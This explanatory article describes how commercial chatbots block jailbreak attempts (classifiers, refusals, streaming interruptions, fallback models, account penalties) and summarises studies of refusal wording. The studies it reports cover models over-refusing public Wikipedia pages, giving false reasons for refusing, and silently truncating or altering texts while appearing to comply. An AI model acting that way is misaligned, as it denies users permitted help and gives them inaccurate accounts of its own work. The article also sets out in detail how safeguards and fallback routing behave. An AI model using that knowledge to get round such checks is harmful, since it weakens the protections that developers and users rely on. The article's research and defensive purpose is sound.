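# How commercial chatbots respond to jailbreak attempts: refusals, interrupted answers and ended conversations

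## The points at which a chatbot can stop a request

A commercial chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is an online service in which people type messages and a large language model writes the replies. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The company behind the chatbot publishes a usage policy that sets out what the service will not help with, such as breaking into computer systems or planning an attack on people. A message to the chatbot is called a prompt. A jailbreak attempt is a prompt or series of prompts meant to make a chatbot produce content that its developer disallows.

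Definitions of a jailbreak differ on what the prompt has to get past. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes carefully crafted prompts that bypass safety filters. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for its flagship model, defines jailbreaks more narrowly, as prompts that get around the model's own training to refuse. A commercial chatbot has both safety filters and this separate training.

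A chatbot can stop a request at more than one point. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists refusals learned in training, system-wide safety classifiers, and offline detection, which runs apart from the live conversation. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that scores a request or an answer for disallowed content and can block it. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs such classifiers alongside the model on both prompts and answers, and its default settings also include blocklists. A refusal may therefore come from the model or from separate software that the user cannot see or talk to.

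### One request, from the prompt to the account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working instructions for something dangerous that the policy bans, and the chatbot declines. The user then rewords the request so that it looks harmless.

The earliest point at which a chatbot can stop a request is before the model starts writing. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes automated tools that scan prompts, uploads and the model's answers. When they flag something, they typically issue a warning or block the model from responding. Microsoft also offers an optional classifier that checks for signs of a jailbreak, whatever the subject. When an input is blocked, the user sees a notice instead of an answer. OpenAI's *Why Was My ChatGPT Prompt Blocked?* gives two broad possible reasons: the content may violate the company's policies, or the prompt may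 look like an attempt to manipulate the system or get around those policies. Either could apply to the user in the example, or to a security engineer with a legitimate reason to ask.

Sometimes a check only delays the answer. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, ChatGPT may run a further automated check on certain requests in these areas. The answer continues if the check clears it; otherwise, the content may never appear. OpenAI adds that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean that the user has broken a rule. The user can try again with a narrower request, but rewording a banned request does not make it allowed.

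A blocked request can also be passed to another model, usually a less capable one, which answers in place of the first. This is called fallback. The user still gets a reply, though it may be worse, and the second model is less able to give dangerous help. In the system that Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes, the response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the application receiving the response can detect the switch. The user can see the switch only if the application shows it.

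If the prompt passes the input check, the model can still refuse by writing a reply that declines all or part of the request. A refusal looks like any other reply. It can give reasons or suggest something else, and the user can argue with it. OpenAI sets the model to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so two people can send the same prompt to the same model and get different replies.

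A chatbot can also decline through partial compliance, giving general information and leaving out the actionable detail without saying that it is refusing. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes something close to this. The company wants ChatGPT to be able to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons while omitting operational instructions that could help someone commit it. The user in the example might receive several paragraphs on the dangers involved and how the authorities regulate them, but no instructions. A user who does not know the subject may not notice that anything is missing.

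Suppose the new wording works and the model begins to write the instructions. Chatbots commonly stream their answers, which means they show the text to the user as the model writes it. Streaming makes the service feel fast but complicates filtering, because a classifier that checks the answer as it is written must judge it from the opening alone, while the user is already reading it.

A developer can hold text back until it has been checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, documentation for Amazon's cloud service for running models, describes a default mode that collects one or more chunks of the answer and checks them before releasing them, which adds some delay. The faster option is to show the text while it is being checked. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, written for developers who add safety checks to their own applications, warns that disallowed text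 may then appear briefly before a check is triggered.

When a check does react, it causes a mid-response interruption, a block that stops an answer after part of it has reached the screen. Anthropic advises developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it, but an application may already have displayed it. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the blocks will continue unless the application removes or rephrases the message that set off the classifier, or clears the conversation history.

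Anthropic's documentation uses "refusal" for these classifier stops as well as for replies in which the model itself declines, although strictly only the model writes refusals and a classifier stop is a block. The model's refusal reaches the developer as ordinary text, while a classifier stop carries a special label. A request that fails Anthropic's input validation returns an error code instead.

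A filter can also wait for the whole answer before judging it, which helps when the first half is harmless and the second half is not. If the service shows nothing until then, the user waits longer and sees either the checked answer or a notice. If the service has already streamed the answer, it can only retract it, which means removing or replacing text the user has seen. In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user who wanted help with an email about a survey deadline describes ChatGPT writing an answer, immediately deleting it and showing a message about policy. Retraction cannot undo what a user has read or copied, and this user had started taking quick screenshots.

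A chatbot service can also stop requests at the level of the conversation or the account. Session termination closes a conversation to new messages. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company gave two of its models this ability in its consumer chat products in August 2025. The model itself is meant to end a conversation only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when a user asks it to. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message in the closed one and continue from there.

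When ChatGPT identifies a request for sexual material involving children, it stops the conversation, displays a warning and, for signed-in users, permanently hides the chat from their history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also suspend the account. Mediafax's *OpenAI va limita accesul adolescenților la informații despre arme pe ChatGPT*, citing Reuters, reports a similar measure for conversations in which someone appears fixated on violence, and adds that several such conversations may lead to a temporary suspension.

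The last group, account restrictions, consists of warnings, limits and suspensions that follow the user beyond one conversation. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the grounds for a warning, so the user in the example could receive one even if every attempt failed. Continued violations can lead to permanent closure of the account. OpenAI says that when it looks for signs of violence, automated systems flag an account or conversation and trained reviewers then assess it in context. If they find a serious enough violation, the company may disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, the severity of the violation and any earlier violations as factors in the choice of penalty, which the user can appeal.

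Each of these stages can also produce a false positive, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request or answer by mistake. Communications of the ACM's *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks* gives the example of nuclear physics students who cannot get information because of the search terms they use. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless cybersecurity and life-science work can trigger its classifiers. How serious a mistake is depends on the stage. A student who is refused by mistake can explain the request in a sentence, but one who is suspended by mistake has to appeal and wait.

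### The responses compared

| Response | Who decides | When it happens | What stays on the screen | What the user can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input block | Classifier | Before the model writes anything | The prompt and a notice | Narrow the request, or contact support |
| Refusal | Model | When the model replies | The whole reply | Reply, explain, or ask for something else |
| Partial compliance | Model | When the model replies | The whole reply, with the detail missing | Ask for more, if the gap is noticeable |
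| Mid-response interruption | Classifier | While the answer streams | Possibly the first part; the application decides | Change or remove the message that caused it, or start again |
| Retraction | Classifier | After the user has seen some or all of the answer | A notice in place of the text | Ask again, or report a mistake |
| Fallback | Classifier blocks; company sets which model takes over | Before the answer or partway through | The second model's answer, sometimes after the first model's opening | Carry on, often with the second model |
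| Session termination | Model (Claude); automatic rules set by the company (ChatGPT) | After repeated abuse, or after one request of the gravest kind | In Claude, the closed chat; in ChatGPT, a warning, and the chat may vanish from the history | Start a new chat unless a suspension follows; in Claude, also edit an earlier message |
| Account restriction | Company, through software and reviewers | During a conversation or later | After a warning, everything; a suspended user may lose access to all chats | Heed the warning, wait out the suspension, or appeal |

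One of the three differences that matter most in judging these responses is how much of the answer the user sees before the stop. An input block shows none of it, while a retraction may come after the entire answer has appeared. In a jailbreak attempt this is nearly all that matters, because part of a set of dangerous instructions may or may not be useful, depending on which part the user sees.

Users do not always learn why a request was stopped. When the model itself refuses, its refusal can include an explanation of any length. When one of Anthropic's classifiers blocks something, the application normally receives a category, such as cybersecurity, and a short explanation, which it may or may not pass on to the user. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify a user of the details and reasons when it takes action. Any explanation that helps an honest user fix a request also gives a dishonest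 user some help in working out what to change.

The responses also differ in whether they affect one message, one conversation or the whole account. A refusal affects only one message. When a chatbot ends a conversation, the user may lose anything from a trivial exchange to weeks of work, which is why Anthropic kept the option to edit earlier messages. A mid-response interruption is aimed at one answer, but it can block everything that comes after it until someone removes the offending message.

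### Why the evidence is uneven

Developers disclose their defences only in part, and an obvious motive is to avoid helping attackers. Communications of the ACM quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team at the time, as saying that no system is perfect, but that many people will give up if a jailbreak takes enough work. On that view, a full description of a filter, including its blocking threshold and training data, would save attackers some of that work. It would also let outsiders check whether the filter does what the company claims.

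As a result, some of the responses in the table are far easier to study than others. Anyone with access to a chatbot can send it a thousand prompts and collect the refusals. The rules for suspending an account are much harder to examine from outside, and a researcher who tried to provoke a suspension would risk losing the account. Even the companies' own published tests can leave out most of the system. The jailbreak results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra come from tests of the model without the safeguards that surround it in the product, and OpenAI says that they measure one layer.

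Documents for developers specify, often in great detail, what Anthropic's or Amazon's servers send to an application, but not what a person using that application will see. A user's complaint records what happened on the screen, but the user can only guess which part of the system was responsible. Even an accurate account of what ChatGPT does may hold for only some of its users. For example, the warnings and suspensions that Business Today describes apply to personal ChatGPT accounts on the web and in the mobile apps, and at the time of its report they did not cover business workspaces or voice conversations.

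## Studies of what models write when they refuse

Researchers have sorted thousands of refusals by wording and stated reason. The wording comes largely from training, and in August 2025 OpenAI changed what its training rewards.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training a model to continue text does not specifically teach it to refuse requests. Developers add that behaviour afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, an automated grader scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

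*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI employees, describes how the company trained o1 and o3, two earlier models that reason in writing before they answer, to apply its safety policies. OpenAI attached the relevant policy to each training prompt and had a model reason about it before answering. A second model checked the results against the policy and threw out the unsafe ones. OpenAI then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the new model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to apply the policy without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

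This kind of training teaches a model either to answer a request fully or to refuse it outright. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI says this approach is strong against openly malicious prompts but brittle when the user's intent is obscured. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two prompts asked o3 for the same figures for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. In its reasoning, o3 treated one prompt as an engineering calculation and answered it in full, but treated the other as a request for weapons instructions and refused in a single sentence. At least one of those replies must have been wrong, since both prompts asked for the same information.

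Questions of this sort are called dual-use, because the same answer can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a short public summary of the work, gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. That person could be planning a display, doing a school project or building explosives. A model can't determine which from the question alone.

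### Safe completions

With GPT-5, OpenAI began basing refusals on the content of the reply instead of the request. Under its older policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused any prompt that came too close to seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the newer policy, the test is whether the model's answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. A model can now answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques. It should still refuse users who state a clear intent to do harm, even when the information is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed.

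The fine-tuning examples teach the model to choose between answering in full, giving general guidance without operational detail, and declining with a brief reason and some alternatives. General guidance amounts to partial compliance if the model does not mention what it has left out. In the pyrotechnics case, GPT-5 explicitly declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

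The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where the grader gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer follows the policy, 0 if it breaks the policy severely or definitely, and something in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it serves the user's wider interests with a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

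*r* = *h* × *s*

Some invented scores show the effect of multiplying helpfulness (*h*) by safety (*s*). Complete instructions for something dangerous might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, which gives a reward of 0. A borderline answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 gets 0.45. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, while a refusal with an explanation and a lawful alternative might get 0.6. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, high helpfulness could have offset low safety. Multiplying them prevents this and also gives the model little reward for a one-line refusal.

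Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other pair was two released products, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times, and a reasoning model graded the answers. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The gains were smaller in the controlled pair, which is the better guide to the effect of the training itself. In that pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts and stayed about the same on the rest, except for a slight decline on malicious requests for help with illicit acts.

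Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. The scale covers only safe answers. A hard refusal gets a 1, the lowest mark, and an answer that adds safety education or context about the risks gets a 2. A model can therefore gain a full point by adding a useful paragraph to its refusal, which the training rewards.

The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Outside reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policies also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and more often found the safe-completion model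 more helpful. All of these figures come from OpenAI, and the prompts came from its users' conversations, so an outside group would have trouble repeating the test.

Others are moving in the same direction as OpenAI. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering a model's answers while it is running, describes a growing body of research that trains models to explain their refusals and offer safer alternatives.

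### Sorting 3,200 replies

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how models from different developers replied to 200 harmful prompts. The researchers took 132 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of test requests for measuring refusals, and 68 from a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to defamation and specialised advice. The researchers sent them to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Qwen. They ran four of these both with and without extended reasoning and counted each version as a separate model, for a total of 16 models and 3,200 replies.

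The researchers coded the replies in three layers. The first records whether the model did what the user asked, fully, partly or not at all. If it did not, the second records the main reason it gave. The third describes the form of the reply, including whether the model declines openly, apologises, criticises the request or provides something else instead. Two of the researchers coded 100 replies by hand, and GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, then coded the full set. On the hand-coded replies, its labels matched those the researchers had agreed on in 95 of 100 cases for the first layer and 72 of 77 for the second.

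Models complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% partly. The prompts were plain requests, so these figures don't measure how often jailbreaks succeed. Not every case of compliance is a safety failure, either. Models declined about 95% of requests concerning violent crime but only 47% of those for specialised advice, where it is easier to argue that an answer does little harm. Compliance ranged from 8% for the smaller of Meta's two Llama models to 38% for a version of Qwen3.

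Another 77% of the replies did not do what the user asked, and the table shows how often each kind of reason appeared in those replies. The examples are invented and involve a user who wants to secretly read a partner's private messages.

| Reason given | Share of non-compliant replies | Invented refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "I won't help with this. Reading your partner's messages in secret would violate their privacy, and it could be illegal." |
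| None | 23% | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Policy | 6% | "I can't help here, because my guidelines don't allow me to assist with getting into someone else's account." |
| Inability | 1% | "I can't do that. I have no way of connecting to a phone or seeing what is on it." |

All four kinds of refusal deny the request, but they assign responsibility differently. An ethical refusal criticizes the request and so, to some extent, the person who made it. A policy refusal cites rules that somebody else wrote. A claim of inability leaves open whether the model would have helped if it could, and a bare refusal gives no reason.

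Ethics and policy are less distinct as reasons for refusal than the percentages make them appear. Companies write safety policies partly on ethical grounds, and many replies mention both. The coding rule classifies those replies by the reason closest to the words of refusal, so the order of two clauses can determine the category.

The models differ widely even allowing for that problem. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Of those unexplained GPT-4o refusals, 72% were the same sentence word for word, an apology saying that it could not assist with the request. The two Llama models also relied mainly on stock sentences. Li and colleagues note that these three models are older than the others in the comparison and suggest that cruder safety training could be the cause.

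Later OpenAI models explain their refusals more often. Bare refusals fell from 92% in GPT-4o to 23% in GPT-5 and 9% in GPT-5.3 without extended reasoning. GPT-4o provided alternative help in 7% of its refusals and GPT-5 in 66%. Researchers outside OpenAI measured these changes, which are roughly what one would expect from a reward that penalises bare refusals. But GPT-5.3 provided an alternative in only 39% of its refusals, and offered to provide one in 85%, up from 52% for GPT-5. To take up an offer, the user has to send another message, and the reply may not be useful.

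Explanations had not steadily become fuller before that, either. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *MASTERKEY* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named the policy at issue when they declined, whereas Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat declined in generic terms. OpenAI's later GPT-4o gave a stock apology that contained less information than the refusals from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 apologised in 4% or fewer. The share of OpenAI refusals that called the request wrong, harmful or inappropriate rose from 4% in GPT-4o to 61% in GPT-5.3. Across all the models, about 40% of replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm criticised the request in this way, even though clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. Replies to these prompts were also the most caring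 in the study, so the same message may express both concern and disapproval.

The broad pattern held when the researchers ran 13 of the models again on a partly different set of 262 prompts. Some of the finer categories are less reliable. For example, GPT-5.5's labels agreed only moderately with the human coders' on whether a reply provided a real alternative, so GPT-5's 66% is best treated as approximate. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.8 as a second coder, but Anthropic's content filter blocked 5 of the 100 test items, leaving them without usable labels.

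### The same pages, every two weeks

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman to track whether models' behaviour changes after release. Every two weeks between July and September 2025, they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social and political topics. They added GPT-5 after its release in August, and gave DeepSeek the pages in both English and Chinese.

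Using Wikipedia text makes the results easier to interpret. The text is public and encyclopedic in tone, so a refusal to repeat it is probably a false positive, at least by the standards of an encyclopedia reader.

The researchers also sent the bare text of every page to OpenAI's moderation endpoint each week to separate the model's refusals from a filter's decisions. The endpoint is a classifier that developers can query directly, and it scores text for violence, sexual content and other categories without writing a reply. It flagged 2.4% of the pages. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%, GPT-5 refused 1.2%, and DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

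The endpoint also flagged different content from what the models refused. Violence accounted for 81.5% of the endpoint's flags, and one flagged passage was a biographical account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. GPT-4.1 most often refused pages about American political figures. DeepSeek refused about 31% of pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4% of them.

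Dai and colleagues counted some error codes from GPT-5 and DeepSeek as refusals, together with refusals in the models' own words. According to GPT-5's error message, OpenAI had limited access to the content for safety reasons, which sounds more like an input block than a model declining. The 1.2% may therefore include decisions that GPT-5 did not make.

Dai and colleagues found that the refusal rate fell from 3.9% with GPT-4.1 to 1.2% with GPT-5, which they see as confirmation of OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refuses less. Their breakdown suggests that most of the drop came from fewer refusals that cited the length of the text. Such refusals made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's total, even after the researchers had shortened the page and tried again, and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, the refusal rates would be roughly 1.2% for GPT-4.1 and 1.1% for GPT-5.

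However, the reason a model gives for refusing may be wrong. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. The GPT models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows people to copy its text. GPT-5 declined to repeat the page on "tech bros" on the grounds that it could not verify recent claims about real people, but it repeated many other pages with such claims. The researchers conclude that models have learned to use these explanations when refusing, and that the explanations may not describe what caused the refusal. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' figure of 70% for ethical refusals, which measures how often models mention ethics when they decline. A model that cites harm may be responding to a single word in the prompt.

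Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter on pages about Israel. In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. OpenAI had announced no policy change on either subject. The researchers suggest ceasefire talks in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication as possible influences, but their only evidence is the timing.

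The numbers behind these jumps are small. The rise to 20% in the abortion category came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, Dai and colleagues ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. This makes it hard to dismiss the refusals as chance, and the researchers think the rate probably did rise. But they had not done the same 100 runs before September, so GPT-4.1 may already have been refusing some of these pages some of the time.

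Refusal counts also miss replies that fail to do the task without saying so. Dai and colleagues found that some models, when asked to repeat a page, summarised it, cut out the unpleasant parts, or agreed to repeat everything but stopped halfway. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek wrote that the island is an inalienable part of China. The researchers left such replies out of their refusal rates and call the practice deceptive. Yuan and colleagues would rate some of this behaviour favourably, since a safe summary partly meets the request.

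Both views have some merit, since an omission can protect people, as when a model leaves out a recipe for a weapon, or mislead them, as when it leaves an atrocity out of a history article. Either way, a falling refusal rate no longer shows that users are getting more of what they asked for.

### What the wording cannot show

None of these collections records what users did next. Li and colleagues suggest that a moralising refusal may shame people or provoke them into arguing. They cite earlier experiments in which participants disliked brief denials, but they did not test users themselves. They base their concern mainly on theories of how people refuse one another politely.

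The wording of refusals also reveals little about safety classifiers. In 2% of cases, Li and colleagues received an error or an empty reply because a filter had stopped the request, and they left those cases out of their analysis of refusals. Filters stopped 19 of the 200 prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19 of those sent to xAI's Grok 4.20, and none of those sent to the Llama and Qwen models. If the filters caught the most extreme prompts, the remaining Gemini and Grok refusals were responses to milder ones, which could affect how stern or gentle those models appear.

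Li and colleagues also reached the models through a service for developers rather than the chatbots' own apps, where a company may run further checks. Dai and colleagues tried to reconstruct what a ChatGPT user would see by counting a page as blocked if either the GPT model or the moderation endpoint rejected it. Their assumption that ChatGPT combines the two this way comes from earlier research.

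## What developers' documents say about blocked answers and model switching

When a filter stops a request, there is no refusal for researchers like Li and colleagues to read, but companies describe these stops in their developer documents. Anthropic's documents are detailed enough to trace a blocked request from the first check to the bill.

Of Anthropic's Claude models that anyone can pay to use, Fable is the most capable for technical work. Opus comes below it, and Sonnet and Haiku are smaller. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable won't help with a hard question about malware, the reason may therefore be its safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge.

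### A block that arrives as a success

Developers use Claude through an API, an interface that lets their programs send prompts and receive answers. Every answer includes a stop reason, a short code for why the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven. The most common means that the model finished normally. Others mean that it reached a length limit or needs the developer's program to run a tool. A safety classifier returns the code "refusal" when it blocks something.

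A response with this code has the web status 200, which means success, so Anthropic warns developers that monitoring based on error rates will never detect it. If the classifier acts before the model has written anything, the response contains no text. An application that prints whatever it receives would then show a blank space, and the user couldn't tell whether the answer had been blocked for safety or the app was broken.

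According to Anthropic's guide to streaming, the "refusal" code is used only for classifiers. But Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers from June, that the model's own refusals also carry this code. Anyone counting these codes to measure how often classifiers intervene would need to check which description fits the model.

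The category that normally comes with a block has five named values:

| Category | What the request could do | Charged if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with malware, exploits or other attacks on computer systems | No |
| bio | Help cause biological harm, for example through dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Get the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer | Yes |
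| general_harms | Break some other part of the usage policy | No |

The category can also be empty, when the block fits none of the five. Anthropic describes this as a normal and permanent possibility. It also warns that the wording of the explanation may change, and tells developers to display the explanation to people instead of writing programs that depend on its wording.

Two of the categories concern competition as much as danger. The restriction on building rival models comes from Anthropic's commercial terms. The rule on internal reasoning is partly a defence against distillation, which is training another model on Claude's outputs. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's safety argument that distillation can copy Claude's abilities without its safeguards. But an engineer who asks Claude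 to write out its full reasoning before each answer, a fairly ordinary request, can get the same kind of block as someone asking for malware.

The engineer may not have typed the words that triggered the block. Instructions to record the model's reasoning can be in a template or tool description that an application sends with every prompt. The classifiers on Fable and Opus check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and anything it has stored about the user from earlier chats. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers Fable 5.1, says that content the user didn't type can trigger a block. A request to summarize a security report, for example, could be blocked because of a passage in the report.

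### Before the first word, or partway through

When a response is blocked before any output, its record shows zero output tokens. An interruption partway through is harder for an application to handle, because it can't know in advance which streamed answers a classifier will stop. The API leaves the stop reason blank when the stream opens and fills it in near the end, when the application may already have displayed several paragraphs.

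Resending a blocked request to the same model usually gets it blocked again, because the offending message is still in the conversation. A developer who doesn't want to remove or reword that message can send the request to a different model.

### Which model takes over

Fallback rests on the idea that the same answer is more dangerous from a more capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, which also covers Opus 5.5, makes this argument about biology. Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the kind of long research projects that could lead to dangerous discoveries. The system would therefore be working as intended if Opus 5 fully answered a biology question that Fable 5 can't answer for safety reasons.

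The destination depends on the first model and on the subject:

| Subject of the request | From Fable 5 or 5.1 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both peaceful and harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Developing frontier language models | An Opus model | Opus 5 | No switch |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Documents conflict | Blocked outright | Blocked outright |

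The first two rows also apply to Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5.

In the last row, two of Anthropic's documents conflict. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, which is the document an ordinary user is likely to find, lists attempts to extract reasoning among the requests that may fall back to Opus. The developer documentation says there is no recommended fallback for that category and tells developers to change the prompt. Blocking outright makes more sense if the aim is to stop distillation, because someone training a copy could also use a second model's answers.

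These safeguards still allow many requests on each subject. Opus 5 and 5.5 will scan source code for vulnerabilities and help fix them, but may pass to another model any request to generate an exploit or run a penetration test, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission. Opus 5.5 will interpret laboratory results and explain symptoms, but may pass on questions about virology or toxicology. Anthropic also says it is refining these safeguards partly by considering "account trust signals", which suggests that the response may depend on who sends the request, as at OpenAI.

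### What happens in the app

In Anthropic's own apps, model switching is on by default. If a user asks Fable 5.1 for help building an exploit, for example, and a classifier flags the request, Claude reruns it on Opus 4.8 in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and the new answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Opus has its own safeguards, so it may also decline. In that case the user can edit the message and try again.

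If Opus answers, the conversation stays on Opus. The user can select Fable again from a menu, but the classifier may flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation, which would cause another switch. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message first.

Users can also turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message for Fable or send it unchanged to a less capable model. The safeguard is equally strict under both settings. For a researcher who needs Fable's abilities and thinks the block was a mistake, the pause may well be more useful than an automatic switch.

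### What happens through the API

On the API, fallback is off unless the developer turns it on. A company that builds a product on Claude therefore decides whether its users get a second answer, an explanation or nothing when a request is blocked.

The simplest option is a setting that lets Anthropic choose the second model. When a classifier blocks a request, the API looks up the recommended model for that category and runs the request there. The developer sends one request and gets one response. If the category has no recommended model, the request stays blocked.

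Developers can list up to three models for the API to try in order, but Anthropic limits which models they can choose. For example, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, only Opus 4.8 can replace Opus 5, and only Sonnet 5 can replace Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5 has no automatic fallback on Anthropic's servers, so developers have to handle the retry in their own software.

Only a classifier block triggers the switch. If Fable is overloaded, the API returns an error and does not try Opus. If the second model is overloaded, the developer gets the original block and the name of a model to try directly. If every model on the list declines, the developer gets the last model's refusal. Anthropic warns that if the second model has too little capacity, developers will get plain blocks instead of fallback answers. Whether a user's question is answered or blocked could then depend on how busy the second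 model is.

Developers also have to set up fallback for every request their application makes. Some applications run several copies of a model at once on different parts of a task, and the fallback setting does not carry over from one copy to another. Bricken and colleagues explain that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, only the copy that is blocked moves to Opus, while the others continue on Fable. The finished program may then contain work by two models, even though the programmer selected one.

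### Staying on the second model

For about an hour after a switch, the API keeps a record of which model answered. If the developer's next request in that conversation has fallback turned on, it goes directly to the second model. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It avoids repeating, and possibly paying for, an attempt that would probably fail again while the flagged message remains in the conversation.

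The record contains the name of the model and a hash of the conversation so far, which is a short code computed from the text, but not the messages themselves. Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so developers have to be prepared for the first model to answer again at any time.

Sticky routing affects harmless questions too. Suppose someone asks Fable about an exploit, gets an answer from Opus 4.8, and ten minutes later asks for help with a spreadsheet in the same conversation. The spreadsheet request can go directly to Opus 4.8, even though no classifier would have flagged it. In Anthropic's apps the effect lasts longer, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

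The response to the second question also contains less evidence of the switch. When a classifier blocks a request and another model takes over, the API marks the point of the handover in the response. Later responses involve no handover, so they have no marker. They still name the model that answered, but an application that uses only the marker to decide when to show a notice would show one for the first answer and none for the rest of the hour.

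Since June, Anthropic has made it easier to detect a model switch that happens before a streamed answer produces any output. Bricken and colleagues wrote then that such a switch was invisible in the stream, although the usage record at the end revealed it. According to the current documentation, a marker now appears at the very start of the answer.

### How streaming changes the answer

If the classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything, streaming makes little difference. The user waits while the first attempt fails, then sees the second model's answer from the beginning.

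The two modes differ when the block comes partway through an answer. Suppose a cybersecurity classifier stops Fable after it has streamed 150 tokens, perhaps 100 words. Those words stay in the response. The API marks where Fable's text ends and passes the text to Opus 4.8, which continues the same response from the last visible word.

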